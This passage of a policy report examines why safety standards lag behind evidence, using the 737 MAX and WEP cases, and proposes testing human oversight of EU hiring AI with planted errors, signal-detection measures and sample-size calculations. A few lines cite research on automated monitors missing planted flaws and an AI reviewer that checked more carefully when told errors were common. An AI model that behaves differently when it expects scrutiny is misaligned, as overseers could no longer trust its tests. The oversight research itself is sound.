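An airliner has to stay safe when a part fails, and its manufacturer may count on the crew to help. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), publishes guidance on how much help manufacturers may assume. In one document, the FAA told them to assume that pilots "will take immediate action" to relieve unusual forces on the controls. A manufacturer may ignore FAA guidance if it can show compliance in another way, so the guidance works somewhat like a harmonised standard.

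Boeing relied on this kind of assumption for MCAS, software that pushed the nose of the 737 MAX down when a sensor indicated it was pitched up too far. The software used only one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time. If the pilots trimmed the nose back up and the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the NTSB, the US accident investigation board, explains how Boeing assessed the danger. Boeing classed an unwanted activation of MCAS as "major", the second of four severity levels, because it expected the crew to notice and respond in time. This class determined how reliable the supporting systems had to be. Boeing tested the crew's response in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, the tail surface that MCAS controlled, but did not simulate the sensor failure that might cause the movement.

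That left out much of what a crew would experience. A faulty sensor also makes the captain's control column shake, as it does before a stall, and triggers warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. Real crews would have to diagnose several problems at once instead of the one given to the pilots in the simulator.

Earlier signs suggested that the assumption was optimistic. A US House of Representatives committee found in 2020 that the guidance allowed pilots about four seconds to respond, although one of Boeing's own test pilots had needed more than ten in a simulator in 2012. When Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds in 2016, it repeated its simulator assessment and did not change the hazard classification.

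On 29 October 2018, a sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta read about 20 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each push until the last few, which they did not fully correct. All 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, the same kind of failure occurred on an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa. That crew apparently did use the switches that cut off the automatic movement, but the nose was already too low to hold without constant force. The electric trim came back on shortly before the crash, MCAS acted once more, and all 157 people on board died.

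A third crew had survived the same fault. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, the pilots turned the system off with the cut-off switches, turned it back on, saw the problem return and switched it off for the rest of the flight. They continued to Jakarta, trimming manually. The NTSB found that the three crews each responded differently, and none in the way Boeing had assumed.

The safety assessment had depended on trained crews reacting promptly, and none of the three crews did. Three flights are too few to show how pilots usually respond, and the NTSB left the analysis of the crews' actions to the accident investigations. The design was also at fault, since a single bad sensor should not have been able to set off the software.

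Regulators grounded the aircraft in March 2019. The FAA let it fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to act only once each time they showed a high angle. The guidance behind the original assessment took longer to change. In September 2019 the NTSB made seven recommendations, including that manufacturers test how pilots respond to all the alerts a failure could produce, as Aerospace America reported. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said there was a gap between the assessment's assumptions and the crews' "real-world experiences", according to AIN (2019).

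Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The act required manufacturers to tell the FAA more about systems that can move the controls without the pilot. It also barred the FAA from certifying new airliners after December 2022 unless their alerting systems help the crew decide what to deal with first. When that date arrived, Congress exempted two unfinished versions of the MAX, on condition that Boeing make other safety improvements.

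In August 2024 the FAA amended its rules on safety assessments with *System Safety Assessments* (2024) and replaced the accompanying guidance, which dated from 1988, with *System Design and Analysis* (2024). A draft replacement had been circulating since 2002. The changes cover safety assessments as a whole, and the FAA had been considering some of them long before the accidents, so they were not simply a response to the NTSB.

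The research is also unfinished. That autumn, advisers to the FAA (2024) still saw an urgent need for experiments on how alerts should direct a crew's attention, and expected the work to take several years. The manufacturers' association GAMA (2023) had already reviewed the recommendations that followed the accidents. In December 2024 it published a method for predicting crew errors, and a year later a guide to choosing representative pilots for tests, according to GAMA's *Flight Deck Human Factors Working Group*.

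Public pressure got the aircraft repaired in about two years, but it had less effect on the general guidance, which applies to aircraft that have not crashed. Rewriting the guidance also required knowledge that nobody had. After 2019, everyone could agree that pilots sometimes respond late, but to replace "immediate action" with something better, a regulator needs to know how late different pilots respond to different alerts.

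### Wi-Fi encryption

The first Wi-Fi standard, IEEE 802.11 of 1997, included an encryption method called Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP). Its designers wanted a wireless network to be about as private as a wired one. They assumed that a nearby eavesdropper could pick up the signal but could not work out the key.

WEP encrypted each packet of data with a secret key that all users of the network shared, combined with a number that was supposed to vary. This number, sent unencrypted with the packet, was 24 bits long, so it had only about 16.8 million possible values. A busy network running at 11 megabits per second could send about 917 full-sized packets a second and would use up all the values in roughly five hours. It then had to repeat them, so an eavesdropper could collect pairs of packets encrypted in the same way.

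Borisov, Goldberg and Wagner described attacks based on such repetitions early in 2001. In August of that year, Fluhrer, Mantin and Shamir published a more serious attack. For certain values of the number, the beginning of the encrypted packet leaks a little information about the secret key, so an eavesdropper who collects enough of these packets can recover the whole key without guessing. A longer key hardly helps, because the number of packets needed grows only in proportion to the key's length.

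Stubblefield, Ioannidis and Rubin carried out the attack within weeks, using an ordinary wireless card. AirSnort, a free program, soon let anyone with a laptop do the same after collecting about five to ten million packets, which could take a few hours on a busy network.

The IEEE, the engineers' association responsible for the standard, was already working on better security, but a complete replacement needed a new cipher that much of the existing equipment could not run. The Wi-Fi Alliance, a group of manufacturers that owns the Wi-Fi trademark, announced Wi-Fi Protected Access (WPA) in October 2002, before the replacement was ready. It based WPA on the finished parts of the IEEE's draft. WPA used a different key for every packet and a much longer counter, and many owners could install it as a software update. The Alliance began certifying products in April 2003.

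The IEEE approved the full standard, 802.11i, in June 2004, and the Alliance required it for newly certified products from March 2006. The interim method lasted about as long as it was needed. Beck and Tews published a partial attack on it in 2008, four years after its successor became available.

This case moved faster than the others for three reasons. First, anyone who doubted the attack could repeat it, and it worked much the same way on every network, so nobody argued about whether the result applied in Germany or to experienced users. Second, engineers agreed on what to do. They could check a proposed repair against the known attacks, and the new cipher had already been through an international competition. Third, the Alliance could act before the formal standard was ready, because manufacturers wanted its logo on their boxes.

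Users were slower to abandon WEP. Canada's privacy commissioner found in 2007 that the retailer TJX had relied on it for too long before thieves stole the details of at least 45 million payment cards. The payment card industry's security standard allowed existing WEP networks until June 2010, almost nine years after the attack on WEP became public.

### Which causes of delay apply to AI oversight

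In the three slower cases, each rule depended on how people would behave, and nobody had tested that properly beforehand. The alarm committee had no data on nurses, NIST had hardly any on users, and Boeing left the other alerts out of its simulator. The drafters of the oversight standard can draw on decades of research, but a clause about override screens in hiring could still contain an assumption that nobody has tested on recruiters.

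Scheduled revisions did not help much either. The alarm committee's 2012 revision and two NIST revisions left the disputed advice largely unchanged. The calculation of the age of the evidence assumed that a committee accepts a sound finding at the first opportunity, so each missed opportunity adds years to that age. The oversight committee could easily miss one too, because nobody on it has to search for new research.

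The alarms changed after a psychologist joined a committee, raised money and spent several years presenting results to people with a vote. The psychologist who made the finding about recruiters would probably have to do the same. Her task might be harder, because the American alarm committee was open to the first psychologist and its parent organisation paid for the research.

A lack of good alternatives slowed the work on alarms and the guidance on pilots. The same problem strongly affects oversight, because the best-studied remedy for automation bias, having people decide before they see the score, has drawbacks. A committee may reasonably hesitate to replace a weak clause with one that could fail in a different way. Testing a change is also harder. An engineer could test the Wi-Fi repair by rerunning the attack, but a new hiring screen needs a trial with enough recruiters, over enough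 months, to show whether they still pay attention.

The visibility of the harm also mattered. Two crashes within five months grounded an entire fleet, whereas nobody could say which patient had suffered because of a melody. Hiring is closer to the second case. An applicant whom the tool wrongly ranked 180th gets the same rejection as everyone else and has no evidence to show an investigator. Hospital alerts fall in between, because a hospital may investigate a serious injury and find the ignored alert in the logs.

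Old equipment will probably be less of an obstacle for AI standards than it was in these cases. Hospitals keep monitors for years, and many early Wi-Fi devices could not run the new cipher, but a company can update its hiring software for every customer overnight. The AI Act's exemption for older systems could reduce this advantage.

AI companies also have better data than NIST had in 2004. Their logs record how often recruiters override a ranking and how long they look at it before doing so. But outside researchers need access to those logs, and companies may be as reluctant to share them as the administrators were to share passwords.

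Copying could quickly become a problem. Employers may write the first edition's override screen into purchasing contracts, and auditors may add it to their checklists. Those documents would still require the screen after the committee had changed its mind, just as the card industry kept requiring new passwords every 90 days. Mistakes about buttons and warnings would probably last longest, because both are easy to copy and inspect.

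### Dates and lags

These cases do not show how often standards fall behind. People wrote about them because something had gone wrong or, in the case of Wi-Fi, because the repair was unusually quick. Nobody writes about a committee that quietly corrects a clause after two years, or one that leaves in a bad clause without anybody noticing. Estimating how common long delays are would require a random sample of standards.

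The lags also depend on which evidence they are measured from. Those in the table are measured from the first public evidence strong enough to justify a change, which is a matter of judgement. For the 737 MAX, that is the first accident. Measuring from Boeing's 2012 simulator session instead would add more than six years.

| Case | Advice or method in force | Evidence against it | Change in the rules | Lag | Change in practice |
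|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical alarm sounds | 2006 | 2006–2008 | July 2020 | 12–14 years | Still slow in 2025 |
| Password rules | 2004 | 2010 | Recommendation June 2017; prohibition July 2025 | 7 years; 15 years | Card industry's 2022 standard kept a 90-day option |
| Pilot response | Before 2012 | October 2018 | Law December 2020; general assessment rules August 2024 | 2 years; almost 6 years | Aircraft corrected by November 2020 |
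| Wi-Fi encryption | 1997 | August 2001 | Interim specification October 2002; full standard June 2004 | 14 months; 34 months | Card industry allowed WEP until June 2010 |

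## Requiring tests of oversight instead of fixed measures

The committee could write a prescriptive clause for the recruiter's screen, which would require a specific measure, such as hiding the tool's score until the recruiter has recorded her own view. Or it could write a performance clause, which would require a result, such as recruiters catching a certain share of the tool's errors, and leave the design to the company. If later research shows that hiding the score doesn't help, the prescriptive clause stays wrong until the committee revises it. Under the performance clause, the company can change its screen as soon as it has tested a better one.

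The same applies when research finds a new measure that works. A company that departs from a prescriptive clause loses its presumption of conformity, but under a performance clause it keeps the presumption as long as the new screen passes the test. The psychologist's finding could then reach recruiters without going through the committee.

The AI Act's essential requirements already take this approach. But engineers cannot measure "effective" oversight until someone defines it, so a standard that only repeated the word would not help them. A performance clause needs a test method and a pass mark, and these can also go out of date. For instance, a test built around single recommendations would reveal little about oversight of an AI agent.

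### Checklists, experiments and the state of research

Langer and colleagues expect compliance testing to fall somewhere between simple checklists and full experiments. Their sample checklist covers whether the overseer knows about the tendency to trust AI too much, whether she has had adequate training, and whether there is a stop button. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) has a much longer list for hiring tools, including whether more than one person oversees each case and whether overseers can adjust rankings. The ranking company could satisfy such a list with a training module, some extra buttons and a folder of documents, and its recruiters might still approve every bad ranking.

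In an experiment, the company would have people oversee the tool for a set period and measure whether they noticed its errors and overrode it correctly. It could also compare several screens. The company would need staff or consultants who know how to run such studies. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by running an experiment when the checklist doesn't give a clear answer.

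Laux and Ruschemeier propose that standards refer to the state of research on automation bias, which would require providers, and ideally deployers, to keep updating their knowledge of its causes and remedies. They suggest that testing each oversight arrangement could be the "gold standard", but they doubt that lawmakers or standards bodies will want to impose the cost on every high-risk system. As a cheaper alternative, they suggest a checklist that psychologists verify against current research.

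They also argue that a warning is not enough. Article 14 requires effective oversight, so in their view a provider has to find out whether its measures to raise awareness worked.

| Requirement | What the ranking company does | What an auditor checks | When the research changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | Adds the listed features, training and documents | Whether each item exists | The list stays the same until someone revises it |
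| State of research | Follows the literature and adapts its measures | Whether the company read the right studies and drew sound conclusions | The duty changes at once, but people may disagree about how |
| Test of results | Runs trials with recruiters | Whether the trial was sound and the recruiters passed | The company can change its design and test again |

### A test with planted errors

A workable test would use recruiters like those who will use the tool, and give them the training and the time per application that the instructions specify. They would review realistic applications, some with wrong scores. The tester would record how many wrong scores the recruiters caught and how many correct scores they rejected. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, recommend planting errors where natural ones are too rare, and using new cases that experts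 have checked independently.

It can be hard to plant a convincing error in a language model's replies. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) are developing a commercial test of how well people work with AI, which they describe in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*. When they told the model to state a falsehood about the test materials, it refused and sometimes explained why, which revealed the planned error. They now use code to insert errors after the model has replied.

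The planted errors should also resemble the tool's real ones, such as misreading a foreign degree or treating parental leave as missing experience. Peh and colleagues recommend including surprising but true statements too, so that people can't pass just by being suspicious. In hiring, the equivalent could be a deservedly high score for someone with an unusual career.

The recruiter should see the whole ranked list, as she would at work. If the tester hands her one application at a time, the test can't catch the mistake of never opening the one ranked 180th. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a similar measure for AI companies, the share of planted flaws that neither automated monitors nor human reviewers catch, including flaws that never reach a reviewer.

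If the employer assigns two overseers, the tester should test them together, because responsibility could become diffuse. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) identified this risk in a hiring example in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. The tester should also check that an override has an effect. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues that organisations should examine whether reviewers were able to change outcomes.

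A second session with comparable applications but no scores would distinguish errors caused by automation bias from errors caused by hard cases. Suppose recruiters judge 80% of the cases correctly on their own, but only 50% when the screen shows a wrong score. The wrong scores then account for a loss of 30 percentage points, and a better screen might recover some of it. If recruiters get 50% right in both sessions, the cases are hard, and a warning about automation bias won't help. The European draft's clause on testing for automation bias could require such a comparison.

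### Why wrongly rejected outputs count

A recruiter who rejects every ranking catches every error, even if they cannot tell good rankings from bad ones. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, deals with this by measuring sensitivity and criterion separately. Sensitivity is how well someone can tell errors from correct outputs. The criterion is how much evidence they need before objecting. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to overseers who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs.

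The usual measure of sensitivity is called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of correct outputs rejected)

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% becomes 0, and 84% becomes about 1. Someone who rejects correct and incorrect outputs equally often has a d′ of zero.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models as overseers, illustrates its measures with an overseer that catches 99% of errors but also rejects 58% of correct recommendations. Its d′ is 2.33 − 0.20, or about 2.12. If another overseer had the same d′ but rejected only 5% of correct recommendations, it would catch about 68% of errors. A test that counted only errors caught would rank the first overseer far above the second, although they are equally good at telling correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

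In a batch of 300 applications with ten wrong scores, the suspicious overseer would catch nearly all ten errors and overturn about 168 correct scores. The cautious one would catch about seven errors and overturn about 15 correct scores.

Laux and Ruschemeier warn that Article 14 may encourage providers to design systems that make users too suspicious of the AI's output. The extra mistakes then harm both the employer and the applicants whom the recruiter wrongly moves down. Oversight that adds mistakes would also be hard to call effective. Gaube and colleagues define effectiveness as a reduction in harm, and the EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), similarly looks for a positive effect on outcomes.

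A minimum d′ would not be enough either. With a d′ of 2.12, an overseer who rejected only one correct output in a thousand would catch about 17% of errors. The standard therefore needs to set a minimum share of errors caught and a maximum share of correct outputs rejected.

### How many planted errors a test needs

Suppose the standard requires recruiters to catch more than 90% of errors. If each judgement is independent, recruiters who catch at most 90% have at most a 0.9²⁹ chance, or about 4.7%, of catching 29 errors in a row. Since this is below 5%, catching all 29 shows with 95% confidence that the recruiters meet the requirement. A test with 28 errors would be slightly too short, because the chance would be about 5.2%.

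If the tester allows one miss, the test needs 46 errors. The chance of at most one miss is then:

0.9⁴⁶ + 46 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴⁵ ≈ 0.048

| Share of errors that recruiters must catch | Planted errors needed with no miss | Planted errors needed with at most one miss |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | 5 | 8 |
| More than 80% | 14 | 22 |
| More than 90% | 29 | 46 |
| More than 95% | 59 | 93 |

A good product is more likely to pass the larger test. Recruiters who really catch 99% of errors would pass the 29-error test about 75% of the time and the 46-error test about 92% of the time. Recruiters who catch 95% also meet the requirement, but they would pass only about 23% and 32% of the time. A company whose recruiters are only slightly better than the pass mark would need a much larger test to prove it.

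The same calculation applies to correct outputs. To show that recruiters wrongly reject fewer than 10% of them, a test needs at least 29 correct outputs with no wrong rejections.

These figures assume that judgements are independent, but judgements by the same person usually aren't. A recruiter who misses one error because she is skimming will probably miss the next one too. If the company tests one careful recruiter on 29 errors, it learns a lot about her but very little about other recruiters.

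To correct for this, statisticians often multiply the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Here m is the number of errors each person judges, and ρ measures how similar one person's results are, from 0 for independent judgements to 1 for identical ones. If each recruiter judges ten errors and ρ is 0.2, the factor is 2.8, so the test needs about 82 judgements instead of 29. The company would therefore need nine recruiters. If one recruiter judged all 29 errors, those judgements would provide only about as much information as four independent ones.

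The correction is approximate, especially with so few people, and the company would need a pilot study to estimate ρ. A stricter option is to pass or fail each recruiter separately. If 29 recruiters chosen at random all passed, the company could say with 95% confidence that more than 90% of such recruiters would pass.

Errors can also be related to each other. Peh and colleagues note that test designers should treat several questions about one case as a single unit, so three errors in one CV should count once. If every recruiter sees the same ten errors, the result may depend on how easy those ten are to spot. Giving recruiters different sets would reduce this problem.

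Choosing the pass mark is harder than calculating the sample size. Judging by the mammogram experiment, requiring overseers to catch 90% of errors might rule out most products, while requiring only 40% would allow oversight that misses most errors. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the European standard on accuracy to leave such thresholds largely to providers. If the oversight standard does the same, a provider could choose a mark it already knows it can meet.

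Requiring people to catch a fixed share of errors could also penalise improvement, because people tend to catch a smaller share as a tool gets better. Suppose an old version is wrong in 10% of cases and recruiters catch 80% of its errors, leaving uncaught errors in 2% of all cases. A new version is wrong in 2% of cases and recruiters catch half of its errors, leaving uncaught errors in 1% of all cases. The new version would fail a requirement to catch 80% of errors, even though it is safer. The standard could instead limit uncaught errors, but a nearly perfect tool would then pass with nobody checking it, which Article 14 doesn't allow. Combining that limit with a modest minimum share of errors caught seems the most reasonable compromise.

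### Tests for medical devices and reactor operators

Medical device makers have for years tested how people use their products. IEC 62366-1, the international standard on the usability of medical devices, requires manufacturers to identify situations in which a user's mistake could cause harm, and to evaluate the interface both during development and when it is finished. It lets them choose the number of test participants.

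The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) 2016 guidance, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices*, recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users, so a device for doctors, nurses and patients would need at least 45. The participants carry out the critical tasks under realistic conditions, usually in a simulation, and the manufacturer investigates the cause of each mistake.

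The guidance draws on an experiment by Laura Faulkner, who had 60 people use the same software and then drew random groups from them. The worst group of 15 found 90% of the known problems, while the worst group of five found 55%. Fifteen people are therefore enough to find most faults in a design, but too few to measure how often users make a particular mistake. If none of the 15 makes the mistake, up to about 18% of all users still could. A test with 15 recruiters would probably reveal an override button that nobody can find, but it could not show that recruiters catch 90% of errors unless each recruiter judged several errors.

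Device tests cost the most when they need scarce specialists, a simulated ward and staff to observe and analyse every session. A hiring test needs only recruiters and computers. If nine recruiters each spent three minutes on each of 50 applications, ten of them with planted errors, the sessions would take 22.5 hours of recruiters' time. Preparing applications whose correct ranking experts agree on would probably cost more than that time.

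The main weakness of device testing is that sessions are short and participants know they are in a test. The FDA recommends waiting between an hour and several days after training before testing, so that people have time to forget some of what they learned. Even with that gap, a test doesn't reproduce the conditions of a nurse hearing the hundredth false alarm of the week. The result also depends on the scenario, as it did in Boeing's simulator tests.

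Gan and Gan describe American rules for nuclear reactor operators that are closer to what long-term oversight needs. To keep an active licence, an operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. Operators also take an operating test every year and practise handling specified abnormal events, on a simulator where needed. These rules require tests of the person as well as the equipment, so for a hiring tool the employer would have to apply them.

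### Cost and realism

Langer and colleagues warn that empirical testing takes significant resources, which is a serious objection for small companies. A small provider may have no psychologist and no customers willing to lend it recruiters. But vague standards also hurt small companies, which can't afford a legal department to interpret them. An industry association could spread the cost of testing among its members by maintaining a pool of checked applications, and a provider could test each product once for all its customers. Someone would have to keep renewing the pool, or companies would adapt their screens to the known cases.

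Even an affordable test may not predict what happens at work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial tasks, and describes a gap between research and practice. In the test above, one application in five contains an error. If the real rate were one in a hundred, a recruiter would have to review 1,000 applications, about 50 hours' work, to encounter ten errors.

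People may well check more carefully when errors are common. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked more carefully as the stated error rate rose, although the experiment did not test people. Knowing that someone is watching probably has a similar effect. Both effects would make recruiters look better in the test than they are at work. A failed test is therefore stronger evidence than a passed one, since recruiters who miss half the errors while being observed are unlikely to do better in their normal work.

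Employers could also plant errors in everyday work. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes measuring how many planted faults reviewers catch over time and comparing their override rate with the machine's measured error rate. The second check takes little work once the company has the logs and a measured error rate. If the tool is wrong in 5% of cases and a recruiter has overridden none of the last 1,000 scores, she has probably missed about 50 errors.

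Planting errors in real hiring requires more care, because a fictional applicant must not take a real person's place on the shortlist. Recruiters may also object to secret tests. The provider could build the testing function and explain it in the instructions, but the employer would have to run the tests, and the requested standards don't cover the employer's duties.

### Fairness cases without an agreed answer

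Testing overseers with planted errors requires a correct answer, and in fairness cases people may disagree about it. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a provider that treats a result as fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and the tool selects four men and three women for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result fails the rule. But the difference is one person, and an employer could reasonably conclude the selection was fair. The overseer also has to consider EU equality law, which relies less on fixed percentages.

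The tester should not mark either answer as wrong in a case like this. The test could use clearer errors, such as two applications that differ only in a period of parental leave but receive very different scores. For disputed cases, the tester could record whether the recruiter noticed the difference and referred it to the right person. Peh and colleagues score some decisions this way, checking whether people refer the ones that aren't theirs to make. This would show whether recruiters notice possible discrimination, though not whether the employer then makes a fair decision.

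### Updates and the duty to follow research

A test result may also become outdated when the company updates its tool. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) reports that how well people spot false matches in face recognition depends on the algorithm and its security setting. Peh and colleagues treat every change of model as a new test. In one of their tasks, they added six facts that made no difference to the human part of the work, and the model's rate of a certain mistake fell from nine in ten to four in ten. An update to the ranking tool could change its errors just as much, even if the screen looked the same.

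A full trial after every monthly update would be unrealistic. The company could run a short check after minor updates and repeat the full test when it changes the model or how scores are displayed. A short check could reveal a collapse in oversight but would probably miss a gradual decline, because catching all ten planted errors only shows that recruiters catch more than 74% of errors, and catching five out of five only shows that they catch more than 55%. The standard would also have to define a minor update, or companies would have a reason to call every update minor.

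A clause on the state of research would give auditors a different problem, because the company's expert could cite experiments in which explanations helped and the auditor's expert could cite others in which they didn't. Laux and Ruschemeier acknowledge that automation bias is hard to prove after the event, since a single decision is rarely enough evidence and reconstructing the process as an experiment would probably cost too much. They therefore expect courts to rely on expert testimony. An auditor with a few days for each company could hardly settle a scientific dispute by hearing experts.

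A clause on research would be easier to audit if the standard also required a test. The company would use the research to decide which errors to plant and which screens to try, and the auditor would look mainly at the results. If several studies showed that recruiters often overlook a particular kind of error, the company would have to include it in the next test. The auditor could then check whether the test left out any well-documented kind of error, without judging whether the company had kept up with all the research.

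## Ways to update standards faster, and what they cost

A standard that requires tests still contains details that go out of date, such as the kinds of error to plant and the pass mark. If a committee waits for the five-year review to revise them, replacing one edition with the next takes about eight years. Companies mostly complain about the wait for a first edition, and several proposed remedies would shorten only that wait. Those remedies would not help a standard take account of psychology studies published after the committee has finished.

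### The proposed Standardisation Regulation

On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation to replace the 2012 law on standardisation. The Commission counts long delays in standard-setting among the "Terrible Ten", the ten biggest barriers in the single market, according to *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives* by KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety in standardisation. Bonini's *Norme tecniche per le imprese, la proposta di regolamento* (2026) reports that the regulation is expected to save €300 million a year. The Commission also expects the average time to produce a standard to fall from six years to four.

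The first measure EUbusiness lists is clearer deadlines for the standards the Commission requests. These would press committees to speed up drafting, which takes most of the time. But the AI committee already missed a deadline of April 2025. A new one would change little unless missing it had consequences, and the most likely consequence is that the Commission would write the rules itself.

The proposal would also let firms use interim documents to show conformity while a committee finishes the full standard, much as the Wi-Fi industry certified a temporary fix before the permanent one was ready. These documents could include technical specifications, which a committee must review within three years. EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) carries a joint statement by the small-business groups SBS, SMEunited and EBC, the builders' confederation. SMEunited's president, Davide Galli,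 thinks citing technical specifications could give small firms the presumption of conformity sooner.

This may be the most useful part of the proposal for human oversight. If following a specification gave companies the presumption of conformity, the committee could write down what seems right in 2028 and correct it in 2031.

Two further measures would bring in work from outside the three European standards bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. The Commission could make more use of external technical specifications, subject to conditions and safeguards, and could let other organisations contribute when a need is urgent or highly specialised. The software industry has wanted similar changes for years. ECIS (2025), an industry group, asked the EU to give bodies such as the web consortium W3C the same status as the three European bodies. It complained that CEN-CENELEC and ETSI compete over IT topics,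 so companies have to spread their experts across both.

The three small-business groups fear that these "designated" organisations could cause fragmentation. A firm that can spare only one engineer to follow one committee might now have to follow three. CEN and CENELEC support faster standards but believe that several parts of the proposal could weaken the system, according to Zazoom's *CEN e CENELEC intervengono sulla proposta della Commissione UE per la revisione* (2026). They point out that their model brings together industry, consumers, researchers and public authorities through national participation. They have a stake in the outcome because they would lose some of their privileged position, but a specialised outside body could well include no consumers or trade unions.

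OpenForum Europe, which promotes open-source software, is much more enthusiastic. Writing on its behalf, Adach (2026) welcomes the proposal in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* and notes that the 2012 law has adapted poorly to fast-moving technologies, particularly software. DIGITALEUROPE's *A European standardisation system fit for global influence* (2025), written a year before the proposal, attributed the main problems to how the Commission and others apply the law, not to the law itself. Some evidence supports this view. The average time to cite a standard has fallen under the existing regulation, and the Commission cited the AI standard on quality management three months after its adoption.

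The European Parliament and the Council still have to examine the proposal. The small-business groups published their *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (SBS, 2026) on 3 December, so the lobbying has only begun. The 2012 regulation took almost 17 months from proposal to adoption. At the same pace, its successor would be adopted in early 2028, after the ranking company's duties have started, and could help only with the second edition of the oversight standard.

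Even then, it is doubtful that it would help. The estimated reduction from six years to four covers the development of a standard, and none of the measures EUbusiness describes shortens the five-year review or requires a committee to reopen a text when research contradicts it. The Commission could request a revision and set a deadline, but preparing a request has taken 1.7 years on average, which would use up much of the time saved.

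### Common specifications

If a committee fails to deliver, the Commission can adopt common specifications, which are its own technical rules. Article 41 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets two conditions. First, the Commission must have requested a standard, and either the standards bodies refused the request, they missed the deadline, the standard deals inadequately with fundamental rights, or it does not comply with the request. Second, no cited standard may already cover the requirement, and the Commission must not expect to cite one within a reasonable period.

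The Commission consults an advisory forum and submits its draft to a committee of national representatives. A company that follows the finished rules gets the same presumption of conformity as it would by following a harmonised standard, while a company that does not follow them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. When the Commission later cites a harmonised standard on the same requirement, it must repeal its own rules.

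The second condition rules out common specifications where a cited standard already covers the requirement, which makes them a poor tool for correcting a standard that research has overtaken. If the cited standard prescribes an override screen that research has shown to fail, the Commission would first have to withdraw the reference, at least in part, and that requires a formal objection from a member state or the European Parliament. Common specifications can shorten the wait when a first edition never arrives, because there is then no reference to withdraw.

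Medical law shows how the Commission writes and updates technical specifications. In 2002 it adopted strict, measurable specifications for high-risk blood tests under the EU's law on diagnostic devices. For example, a screening test for HIV antibodies had to detect all of at least 400 samples from people with HIV-1, and correctly clear at least 99.5% of 5,000 blood donors. The Commission amended the specifications twice in 2009 and again in 2011, then left them unchanged for more than seven years before amending them in 2019 and 2020.

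A later attempt went less well. The 2017 law on medical devices extended its rules to products without a medical purpose, such as coloured contact lenses and wrinkle fillers, and originally required common specifications for them by May 2020. The Commission didn't adopt them until December 2022, more than two years after that deadline, so taking the work away from the standards committees doesn't guarantee speed.

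The EU is nevertheless extending the method. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), issued in May, would add common specifications to more product laws, including those on machinery, batteries and protective equipment. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a working document for the negotiations, shows the Commission's text beside Parliament's and the Council's versions.

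Kommerskollegium's *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's National Board of Trade, warns that adding such rules to individual laws before the general reform could create fragmentation and uncertainty. Nobody has resolved who holds the copyright if the Commission borrows from existing standards. The small-business groups would accept common specifications only as a last resort. The underlying dispute is about legitimacy. A standards committee needs broad agreement among people who will have to apply the text, whereas officials can write a rule that no manufacturer thinks workable. However, national representatives examine the Commission's rules and a court can review them, so a committee of company engineers does not have an obviously better democratic claim.

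The dispute is still hypothetical for AI. The European Commission replied to the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that it was concerned about the delays but was not planning common specifications under Article 41 at that stage. It said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider if CEN and CENELEC delivered standards that failed its assessment. Holding off is probably sensible for oversight, because officials who wrote their own clause on explanations would have to rely on the same changing experimental evidence as the committee.

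### Keeping the fast-moving part separate

Some parts of an oversight standard go out of date faster than others. A duty to test whether recruiters catch errors could stay the same for decades, while a list of the errors that recruiters typically miss might need changing every time a new kind of model comes into use. Putting the list in a separate document would let a committee revise it without reopening the one that contains the duty.

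European standards for electronic signatures already work roughly like this. ETSI lists its recommended cryptographic algorithms and key lengths in a separate technical specification, TS 119 312. Since 2017, ETSI has issued a new version every year or two on average without rewriting the standards on signature formats each time, and if someone breaks an algorithm, it only has to change the list.

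An annex to the oversight standard would not achieve this under the current rules, because changing an annex means amending the standard, which requires an enquiry. The fast-moving part has to be a document in its own right. A possible division for human oversight would be:

| Document | What it could contain | How soon it could change | Presumption of conformity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard | The duty to test oversight, the pass marks, a working override | About eight years, or sooner if the committee chooses | Yes |
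| Technical specification | The test method and the kinds of error to plant | Review within three years | Not now, perhaps under the new regulation |
| Commission guideline | Examples of screens and measures that did well or badly in trials | Whenever the Commission decides | No |

The pass marks belong in the first document because they decide which products are lawful. If a small group could raise the required share of caught errors from 60% to 80% in an afternoon, the company would have no certainty that its product would stay lawful, and national members could rightly object that their vote had been pointless. Adding "misread foreign degrees" to the list of errors for next year's test is a much smaller decision.

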